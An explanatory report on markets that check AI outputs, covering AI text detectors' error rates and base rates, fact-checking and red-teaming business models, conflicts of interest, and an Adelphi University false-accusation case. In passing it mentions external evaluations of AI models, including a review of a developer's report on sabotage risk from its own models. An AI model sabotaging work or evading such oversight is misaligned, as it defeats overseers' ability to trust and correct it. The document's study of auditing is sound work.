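# Incentives and failure modes in markets that audit AI outputs

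## Who checks the output of AI systems, and who pays them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write essays, computer code and answers to questions about the news, in quantities too large for people to check by hand. Outside companies, charities and public bodies offer to check this output. Some judge a single text, while others judge the model (the trained program that produces the text) or the company that makes the model. Schools, publishers, governments and AI developers act on the results. From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of the largest AI developers.

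Here, a checker is any outside organisation that judges AI outputs or models. The checked party is the person or company whose text, product or model it judges. The relying party is whoever acts on the verdict, such as a school, a customer, a regulator or the public. In most markets, people use what they pay for, but the money for checking may come from the relying party, the checked party, donors or the state. Who pays varies a good deal between types of checker.

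### Four trades and their customers

Text detectors estimate whether a person or an AI system wrote a passage. Turnitin, which has sold plagiarism checks to colleges since the early 2000s, added an AI detector within six months of ChatGPT's release. According to CalMatters' *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), the California State University system spent over $1.1 million on Turnitin in 2025, including $163,000 for the AI detector. Colleges pay per student, and once they connect the software to their online course system, it scans every assignment by default.

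Turnitin's AI detector reports the percentage of a text that AI probably generated. According to Turnitin's *How to access the AI Writing Report*, instructors see only an asterisk for results between 1% and 19%, because false positives are more likely in that range. The instructor decides what to do with the result. The student may never see it, which Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, gave as one reason Washington State University dropped the product.

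Fact-checking services judge whether claims are true, regardless of who or what made them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also checks chatbots. Its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* describes how analysts pick ten false claims in circulation and turn them into 30 prompts per chatbot, some written as an ordinary reader would and some as a propagandist would. The result is a failure rate, which was more than 28% across 11 leading chatbots in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Readers could use such a figure to choose a chatbot, although in the first year of its audits NewsGuard normally published only the aggregate and did not name the products. Developers can use it to find faults, and NewsGuard sells them custom testing and licences to its database of false claims.

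On average, fact-checking organisations get most of their income from grants and from Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), grants made up 46.2% of the average organisation's income in 2025, and another 34.3% came from a programme in which Meta pays outsiders to check posts. Meta's share had been 45.5% before the company announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States, according to the network's summary. Only 10.9% of organisations got no more than 24% of their income from any one source.

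Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. Irregular, an Israeli company, does this for AI developers. It tests how useful a model would be to a malicious user and how well the model withstands attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. The developer can use the findings to add safeguards or hold back a release. Irregular's founders told Calcalist that their revenue comes from "the largest labs in the world", naming OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government is also a client. Writers on auditing use the term "auditee-pays model" when the party being checked chooses and pays its checker.

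Evaluation firms measure what AI models can do or how they behave, and often publish the scores. METR, one of the best known, tests models for dangerous capabilities and has also written a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Outsiders often learn of such findings from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these cards sometimes don't name the evaluator, that the evaluators' contracts are typically confidential, and that evaluators depend on the companies for access and sometimes for funding. Several of them work at evaluation organisations, including METR, so they know the terms first-hand but would also gain from a larger market. Britain and the United States run and fund public institutes that test models before release.

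| Trade and example | Checked party | Relying party | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detection (Turnitin) | Student | Instructor and college | Relying party |
| Fact-checking (NewsGuard) | Chatbot developer | Readers; the developer itself | Checked party, for custom tests and data; donors and platforms in most of the trade |
| Red-teaming (Irregular) | AI developer | The developer, then its customers and the public | Checked party; the state for government work |
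| Evaluation (METR; public institutes) | AI developer | Customers, governments, the public | Varies: the state for public institutes, sometimes the checked party |

The roles in the table's rows can overlap in practice. Many students run their own essays through detectors before handing them in, so the person being checked can also be a customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: to confirm the developer's tests, to test again by other methods, and to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. An assessor in the third role is closer to a contractor than to a checker, even if the developer later cites the work as outside scrutiny.

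Figures for the size of the market are patchy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in British AI assurance, with about 12,500 staff and £1.01 billion of gross value added (output minus the cost of bought-in inputs) in 2024. Its definition of assurance includes work that developers and users do on their own systems, and independent firms make up a relatively small part of the sector. The roadmap also projected £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, but this figure calls for some caution because the document also promotes the industry.

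Company figures give a rough sense of where the money goes. Turnitin licenses its software to more than 16,000 institutions with 71 million students. Pangram, a younger detector company, raised $9 million in July 2026. Irregular reported $80 million in funding and "millions in annual revenue" in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. According to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026), there were 437 fact-checkers worldwide in mid-2026, only 27 below their peak, but about three-quarters of those who answered their network's survey called their finances vulnerable or in crisis.

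### Wrong verdicts and base rates

A checker can make two kinds of error. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines both for text. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as AI-written. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it passes as human. Other kinds of checkers can make the same errors. For example, a fact-checker can call a true claim false, and a red team can miss a weakness.

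Detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI text. CalMatters reported that Turnitin had raised its threshold, and that its detector misses much AI writing partly as a result.

Neither rate tells an instructor how likely it is that a particular flag is right. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all items checked that really have the fault. Bassett and colleagues (2026), whose calculation appears in Mount Royal University's *Advisory*, imagine a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human papers and catches 90% of AI-written ones. Suppose that it scans 10,000 papers. If 1% of them are AI-written, it catches 90 of those 100 papers and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 20% are AI-written, it catches 1,800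 and wrongly flags 80, and about 96% of its flags are right. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *t* (one minus the false negative rate) and false positive rate *f*, the share of correct flags is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The detector is the same in both cases. The school cannot tell which case it is in, because it does not know how many of its students use AI.

Buyers do misread false positive rates. The University of Liverpool told staff in its *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* that a 1% false positive rate means about one in 100 claims of AI use is false. That confuses the share of human-written papers that get flagged with the share of flags that are wrong. Davis made a smaller error by multiplying all 148,547 assessments that Washington State scanned in autumn 2024 by 1% to get almost 1,485 potential false accusations. The rate applies only to the human-written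 assessments, so at 1% his figure is an upper limit.

### Why buyers cannot judge the checker

Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after the purchase. Car repairs are the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. By contrast, a shopper can inspect a chair before paying for it, and a diner can judge a restaurant after eating there.

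AI detection fits the description closely. Turnitin's older plagiarism software shows the source that a student may have copied, so an instructor can compare the two passages, but an AI detector has no original to show. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection* (2026), Pangram trained its classifier on human writing from before 2021, paired with AI-generated text, and the classifier estimates which of the two a new passage resembles. If the student denies using AI, the instructor often has no further evidence to settle the question, and so never learns from experience how often the detector errs. The people who sign the contract may have even less direct experience with the detector. CalMatters spoke to administrators who defended their institutions' licences but did not use Turnitin in their own courses.

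Red-teaming is only partly a credence good. When a tester breaks a model, the developer can verify the result by repeating the attack. When the tester reports that nothing worked, the developer can't easily tell whether the model is strong or the tester made little effort, and a customer who reads one line about the test in a system card has even less information. Fact-checks are easier to inspect because readers can follow the sources, but readers who do that every time have little need for the service.

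Outside trials can fix some of this. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on texts whose origin they already knew, which ordinary buyers can rarely do. Without such trials, buyers rely on the seller's figures. SiliconANGLE observed that Pangram's accuracy claims seem to rest mainly on internal benchmarks. The British government conceded in its roadmap that the quality of AI assurance services is "currently unclear". It found some certificates of competence, but none from a nationally accredited body. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, is now working on professional standards.

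### Four ways such a market fails

Some wrong verdicts are honest mistakes by the checker. Joshua Hurst, a California student, told CalMatters that Turnitin flagged an assignment he had written without ChatGPT and tidied with Grammarly, a writing assistant that now uses AI.

In evasion, the party being checked changes the work to get it past the checker. A student can run AI text through a humanizer, a tool sold to rewrite such text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Davis named Undetectable.ai as a humanizer that was becoming more effective.

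A checker has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain from one verdict over another, even if it never acts on that interest. NewsGuard publishes chatbots' failure rates, sells chatbot makers help in lowering them, and in June 2026 launched a rival chatbot at $6 a month, according to Stelter's *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*. One of its chief executives told Stelter that the weaknesses of the leading models were part of why the company saw an opening. This does not show that NewsGuard skews its results. The same summer, it supplied the false claims and the fact-checks for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots did rather well in that experiment, though NPR's journalists did the grading.

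Capture occurs when a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose fatal crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify its own work and deferring to its judgement.

The right remedy depends on which of these causes is responsible. Better measurement reduces honest error but doesn't help when a checker would rather not look. Paying the checker from a neutral fund may remove a conflict of interest, but it doesn't stop students from using humanizers. From outside, though, the causes are hard to tell apart. If a detector misses AI-written essays, it may be inaccurate, students may have used a humanizer, or the seller may have set a lenient threshold because colleges complain more about false accusations than about missed cheating.

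### Texts, models and companies

People use "audit" for checks on very different things. Checking a single text means finding out who wrote it or whether it is true. Testing a model means running it on a sample of prompts, from 30 to many thousands, and inferring how it will behave on other prompts. Auditing a company's practices means examining its records, staff, security and decisions, as well as its technology, to see whether its claims are accurate and it meets the standards that apply to it.

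Evidence about one kind of AI product may not carry over to another. In the NPR experiment, chatbots debunked state propaganda about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time, even though Google and Microsoft make both chatbots and search summaries. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. This change removed the reported failures but doesn't show whether Bing does any better on questions NPR didn't send.

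Tests of a model are weaker evidence about the company that developed it than about the model itself. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one component as if it settled the risk of the whole. A model could pass every test while its developer guards it poorly against theft, or while staff use a more capable model internally that no outsider has examined. Developers also update their systems often, and a test result applies only to the version tested. Evidence about the company can likewise be a poor guide to the model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a developer's safety documents record the intended design, which may differ from how the system operates.

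Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Running a dangerous-capability test produces a new fact, while reviewing a developer's risk report means judging an argument based on facts that mostly came from the developer. Buck thinks the two need different skills and perhaps different organisations, and criticises Brundage and colleagues, among others, for not separating them. The objection has some force because Buck also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter during the riskiest period, and an auditor who depends on the company for the rest can be misled even if their reasoning is sound.

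Brundage and colleagues use a scale of four assurance levels to address auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and consider METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report one of the first audits to reach the lowest.

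## How accurate are AI text detectors?

Text detectors are much easier to test than AI companies, because researchers can collect writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, have AI models write comparable passages, and count a detector's errors on both. In such tests, when given a few hundred words, the best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of human texts and miss almost nothing that a model wrote from a simple prompt. Detectors in 2023 were not this accurate, and some still aren't. The tests leave out some of the writing that schools check.

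### Scoring how predictable the words are

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To score a finished passage, a detector runs it through such a model and records the probability of each word that the writer actually used. If the passage has *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If every word in a text has a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. If the probability is one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. AI models mostly choose probable words, so this kind of detector treats low perplexity as a sign that AI wrote the text.

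GPTZero, an early commercial detector, also measured how much perplexity varies within a passage. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), it used the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities, which it called "burstiness". People tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones, while AI text is more even.

Perplexity methods can mistake human writing for AI output because people write predictable text too. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that these methods fail on the Declaration of Independence, because language models were trained on it and can predict its words. Writing that uses common words and simple sentences may also be misclassified. Detectors also rarely have access to the model that wrote the text. Early GPTZero, for example, scored ChatGPT's writing with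 GPT-2, a much older and weaker model.

Any text on an unusual topic is hard for a language model to predict, and some later detection methods partly correct for this. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) describes Binoculars, a free detector that compares the predictions of two language models. The comparison is meant to account for how hard the passage should be to predict given its topic.

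### Training a classifier on labelled examples

The other approach is to show a neural network many texts with the labels "human" and "AI" and let it learn the difference. Emi and Spero work for Pangram, and their report explains how the company did this in 2024:

1. Collect human writing from 2021 or earlier. Pangram had about 28 million documents.
2. For a sample of these, have language models write a "mirror" of each one, with the same topic and length. Otherwise the network might learn to recognise the topics that chatbots like to write about.
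3. Train the network on both. Accuracy stopped improving at about 40,000 examples for each type of text.
4. Run the trained network over the rest of the human documents and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
5. Add those documents to the training set with a new mirror for each, and train again. Repeat for as long as the network gets better.

Most human documents are easy to classify, and training on them adds little to the network's accuracy, so Pangram's retraining steps concentrate on the hard ones. Emi and Spero report that this retraining cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on documents kept out of training. Student writing benefited less because only 23,000 of Pangram's 28 million documents were student texts, too few for the retraining steps.

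A trained classifier can also be inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. It caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Jabarian and Imas varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 means certainly AI, and recorded false positives and false negatives. The AI passages in this table are by Claude Opus 4. At the high setting, it was the hardest of their four models to detect for each of the three detectors except Pangram.

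| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged, at 0.1 and at 0.9 | AI passages missed, at 0.1 and at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 0.27% → 0.11% | 29.9% → 42.4% |
| Pangram | 0.10% → 0% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% → 0.71% | 2.9% → 3.0% |

At the higher threshold, Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flags about three fewer human passages out of nearly 2,000 but misses roughly 250 more AI passages. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens to people whose writing is flagged. GPTZero's error rates hardly change with the threshold, which implies that nearly all its scores lie close to 0 or 1.

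### Non-native writers in 2023

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from the first months after ChatGPT's release. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

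The researchers suspected that predictable wording was the cause. They had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average flag rate fell to 11.77%. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, their rate rose to 56.65%. This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation. It also implies that a student could lower the risk of a false accusation by letting an AI model edit the essay.

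Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2. Turnitin objected that the study hadn't tested its product and that the TOEFL essays all had fewer than 150 words. The company raised its minimum length to 300 words, so it evidently agreed that short texts were a problem.

### Commercial detectors since 2025

Jabarian and Imas used a much larger set of texts, including 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from about 80 words for the Amazon reviews to about 970 for the novel excerpts. Four AI models wrote passages to match. The researchers tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector built on RoBERTa, an older language model.

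A score of 0.8 means different things in different detectors, so to compare them, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to flag at most about 0.5% of human passages, then counted the AI passages it missed. Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and the RoBERTa detector missed more than 99%.

With the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, GPTZero missed every AI passage because it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. The lowest rate it could otherwise reach was 0.71%, a difference of four or five passages in a set of this size. With the cap at 1%, it missed only 0.2% to 2.9% of AI passages.

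Jabarian and Imas set the detectors' thresholds on the same passages they used to count errors, which makes all the detectors look slightly more accurate than they are. A college would have to choose its threshold before seeing the essays. None of the human-written passages were student essays, and half came from novels.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test with the detectors available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 published authors. The passages were split evenly among blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4%, and 16 of those were fiction.

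Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from short prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. Pangram caught them all, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 older human texts and on AI text from newer models.

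If both detectors are this accurate, they should almost always agree, but they often disagreed on real newspaper articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which Emi and Spero co-wrote, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second group as AI. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so either detector may be wrong. Some of the articles may also mix human and AI writing, which the tests above leave out and which is probably common in schools.

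### Students and non-native writers in 2026

The closest thing to an independent test on student writing is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). It analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The applications from 2020 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, except possibly a handful submitted in the final day before the 2022 deadline. GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of the essays from each of those years as AI-written, and Pangram flagged 0.1% or less. The researchers found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken the TOEFL or a similar test.

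Those low rates depend on a strict definition of a flag. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only if the detector labelled it "AI", and for GPTZero only if the label came with high confidence. Both products also have a "mixed" label for text that is part human and part AI. When "mixed" labels and labels of any confidence count as flags, the false positive rate is 1.0% to 1.6% for GPTZero and 1.4% to 2.8% for Pangram. The detectors are therefore much less accurate than the headline figures suggest when an instructor treats "mixed" as grounds for an accusation.

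A student's chance of being falsely flagged at least once also grows with each paper. In 2022, GPTZero's strict label wrongly flagged 0.3% of the essays, but 1.4% of the applicants had at least one essay wrongly flagged. If a student submits 40 papers during a degree, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At 0.1% per paper, it is about 4%.

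None of these tests includes Turnitin, so the evidence on its possible bias comes mostly from the company. Turnitin tested its detector and found no statistically significant bias against English learners in documents above its minimum length. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin did find a significant difference below 300 words. It also notes that the evidence of detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI is so far anecdotal.

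In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing company. On about 105,000 documents from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method that ranks words by their predictability. All four simple predictability methods flagged more than 99% of the documents. The researchers rescaled every detector's scores and applied a single threshold of 0.5, so a better threshold might lower some of these rates. They didn't test any commercial products.

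Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version a native speaker had edited. If non-native phrasing causes the false flags, editing should reduce them. It did for a classifier called MAGE, whose false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. But the rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which scores predictability, possibly because professional editing makes academic prose more conventional and so easier to predict. Liang and colleagues' explanation may hold for short exam essays but not for non-native writing in general.

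On balance, the bias reported in 2023 seems to have largely disappeared from the leading commercial detectors, at least for texts of several hundred words, though it may well persist in free tools and short texts. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still opens with the old 61% result and describes international students as the group whose writing these tools misclassify most. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical education, gives a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native students across six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. A university can't apply that median to a product it is about to buy unless the experiments used a recent version of the same product.

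Without a detector, an institution has to rely on its staff, who may be less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would rate the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How many flags are right?

Bassett and colleagues describe a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1% of the papers, more than half of the detector's flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 10%, or 1,000 papers out of 10,000, the detector would correctly flag 900 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 human-written papers, so about 9% of its flags would be wrong.

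The next table repeats this for other false positive rates. The lowest rate is close to what Isley and colleagues found with the strict labels, 4% is Originality.ai's rate in Epoch AI's test, and 61% is the average from 2023.

| False positive rate | Wrong flags if 1% of essays are AI-written (90 correct flags) | Wrong flags if 10% are AI-written (900 correct flags) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 |
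| 1% | 99 | 90 |
| 4% | 396 | 360 |
| 61% | 6,039 | 5,490 |

The real base rate of AI-written essays is uncertain. In a 2026 survey cited by Do, 12% of British undergraduates reported putting AI-generated text straight into their assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. Many of those students presumably did it only some of the time, so the share of essays that AI wrote outright could be much lower. But students may also under-report it.

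### Zero errors in 495 passages

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent passages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a rate as implausible if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", the limit for the 495 passages in Epoch AI's test is 3/495, or about 0.6%. At that rate, a college that scans 10,000 human essays would wrongly flag about 60.

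The formula holds only if the passages are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each author and acknowledges that they are not fully independent. If one passage by an author gets past the detector, the other four probably will too. A sample of *n* passages, with *m* per author and a correlation *r* between their results, is equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent passages. A correlation of 0.25 would halve the sample and raise the limit to 1.2%. With a correlation of 1, all of an author's passages would get the same result, leaving only 99 independent observations and a limit of 3%.

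The admissions data suggest that the correlation between errors on the same person's essays may be small. GPTZero wrongly flagged roughly five times as large a share of applicants as of essays, as one would expect if the errors fell on different people each time. But the 0.6% limit also applies only to writing like the sample, and well-known authors may be easier to recognise as human than first-year students.

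Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study. By the same rule, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.3%. They also found no false positives in 3,907 essays by school students learning English, which is much stronger evidence and puts the upper limit below 0.1%.

### Why sellers and outside testers report different figures

Results for the same brand of detector can vary widely between tests. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's test but only 0.25% of the novel excerpts in one of the comparisons by Jabarian and Imas. Epoch AI used published short fiction, the default verdict and a 2026 version of the product. Jabarian and Imas used novels from before 2000, a threshold they had tuned to those novels, and a 2025 version. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

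Accuracy also depends on text length. In the 2025 study, Pangram wrongly flagged almost no long passages, but it wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews with fewer than 50 words. A seller that refuses to score short texts, as Turnitin does, can truthfully quote a lower error rate than one that scores texts of any length.

Sellers also choose what counts as an error. Turnitin's error rate of less than 1% covers only documents in which the detector finds more than 20% AI writing, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), and the company calculates a separate rate for individual sentences. Turnitin checked the document rate on 800,000 papers written before the release of GPT models, a sample large enough that chance barely affects the result, but outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Jabarian and Imas complain that companies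 across the industry often base their accuracy claims on private data.

A vendor's choice of test set can also make its competitors look bad. On Pangram's own benchmark in 2024, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.24% of human texts and GPTZero missed 10.02% of AI texts. A year later, in an independent test by Jabarian and Imas, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of human texts and GPTZero missed no more than 3% of AI texts. Both products may have improved in the meantime. Pangram came first in the independent test too, but by a smaller margin.

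Sellers and independent researchers both measure false positives on old writing, because it is the only kind they can be confident was written without a chatbot. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) suggests that testing only on old writing may matter, though its two sets of results differ on how much. In one set, GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but GPTZero flagged 8.9% and Pangram 14.9% of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. In the other set, GPTZero's rate was 1.3% for the older abstracts and 1.5% for the newer ones, while Pangram's was 0.3% and 3.3%. Some of the more recent authors probably used AI. But if people who read chatbots' prose every day have begun to write more like it, some of these flags are false, and tests on older texts can't show how many.

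## Who bears the cost of a false accusation?

A college that buys a detector pays for the licence and gets help against cheating. When the detector wrongly flags an honest essay, most of the harm falls on the student, who didn't choose the product and has no contract with the seller. A novelist is in the same position when a publisher scans a manuscript. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. A buyer who ignores part of this harm will accuse people on evidence that is too weak.

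### How sure should an accuser be?

Suppose an instructor has seen the detector's result and now thinks that AI wrote the paper with probability *p*. Let *C* be the cost of accusing an honest writer and *M* the cost of a miss, that is, of letting an AI-written paper through. An accusation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the writer is honest with probability 1 − *p*. Saying nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. The instructor should therefore accuse only if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

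*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a miss (*C* = 20 and *M* = 1), the instructor needs to be 20/21 (about 95%) sure. Suppose the college bears only a tenth of *C*, through complaints and the occasional lawsuit, and the student bears the rest. The college then acts as if *C* were 2, and the required probability falls to 2/3 (about 67%).

The gap matters for flags that are probably right but not almost certainly right. In the earlier example where AI wrote 10% of the papers, 900 of the detector's 990 flags were right, or 91%. Accusing all 990 writers avoids 900 misses, which prevents 900 units of harm, but the 90 false accusations do 90 × 20 = 1,800 units of harm, for a net loss of 900. The college bears only 180 of the 1,800, so the policy looks like a gain of 720 to the college.

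A Turnitin score of 100% means that the detector classified all of the text as AI-generated. It may be wrong about all of it, so the detector's score is not the probability *p*.

The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on what follows the flag. If a needless conversation with a student does about as much harm as missing a case of cheating, a 50% probability that AI wrote the paper is enough to justify one. The conversation may then supply the evidence needed to meet a higher standard. At 91%, the odds are 10 to 1 that AI wrote the paper, while a 95% standard requires about 20 to 1. One more piece of evidence would close that gap if it were twice as likely to appear when a student had cheated as when the student was honest, provided that it doesn't share the detector's errors.

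Buyers may also ignore part of *M*, because honest classmates and future employers bear much of the loss when cheats earn good grades. A college that bore a tenth of both losses would be back at 95%, and one that heard a lot from angry students and nothing from employers would accuse too rarely. The incentive problem can therefore lead a buyer to accuse too often or too rarely, though an accused student has more reason to complain than a classmate who never learns of the cheating.

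### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

Orion Newby, who has a diagnosis of autism, entered Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. That November he handed in an essay for a world civilisation course, with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. According to the court's decision, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Professor Micah Oelze gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for using AI, based on a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he told the university that both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

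On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the academic integrity officer, notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation. He had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would put a hold on his registration. Oelze, the professor, had expected Lacombe's team to reach its own decision, and emailed Newby the next day to say that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Lacombe rejected Newby's appeal within two days, citing a group of faculty who had reviewed the report.

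Newby sued in July 2025. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline, and a judge can intervene only if the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. In January 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber found that Adelphi had done both. Oelze's email undermined the charge, which left the finding and the rejected appeal without a rational basis. Adelphi's code of conduct promised an advisor of the student's choice, and Newby never had one. Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. He had also ruled on the appeal against his own decision, which in Marber's view made the right of appeal meaningless.

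Marber annulled the finding, rescinded the sanction (a workshop) and ordered Adelphi to expunge the record. Clearing his name took Newby 14 months. He had also asked for his tuition and costs, but Marber denied every request not specifically addressed in the order, so Newby got no money.

The court did not rule on how accurate AI detectors are, or on which of the three was right about this essay. ZeroGPT's results deserve some suspicion. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors, and ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76% AI. Adelphi still had to consider the evidence before rejecting it. With a proper hearing, and without the professor's email, the university might well have won on the same Turnitin score.

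A Minnesota case supports that reading. The law firm Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam, a far heavier penalty than Newby's. The student's professor used no detector and relied on differences from his earlier writing and on ideas the course hadn't covered. A federal court dismissed the student's complaint in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal.

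Lawsuits like Newby's make colleges bear a larger share of *C*, but probably not a large one, because few students are likely to sue over being sent to a workshop. With *C* = 20 and *M* = 1, a college would have to bear 45% of the cost before its standard reached even 90%.

### The Workado order

The accused have even less power over the company that sold the detector. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has acted against one such company, but over its advertising. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado advertised its text detector as over 98% accurate on all types of text from ChatGPT and similar programs. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the detector's model to classify only academic writing, while its customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text,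 the detector was about 53% accurate in tests.

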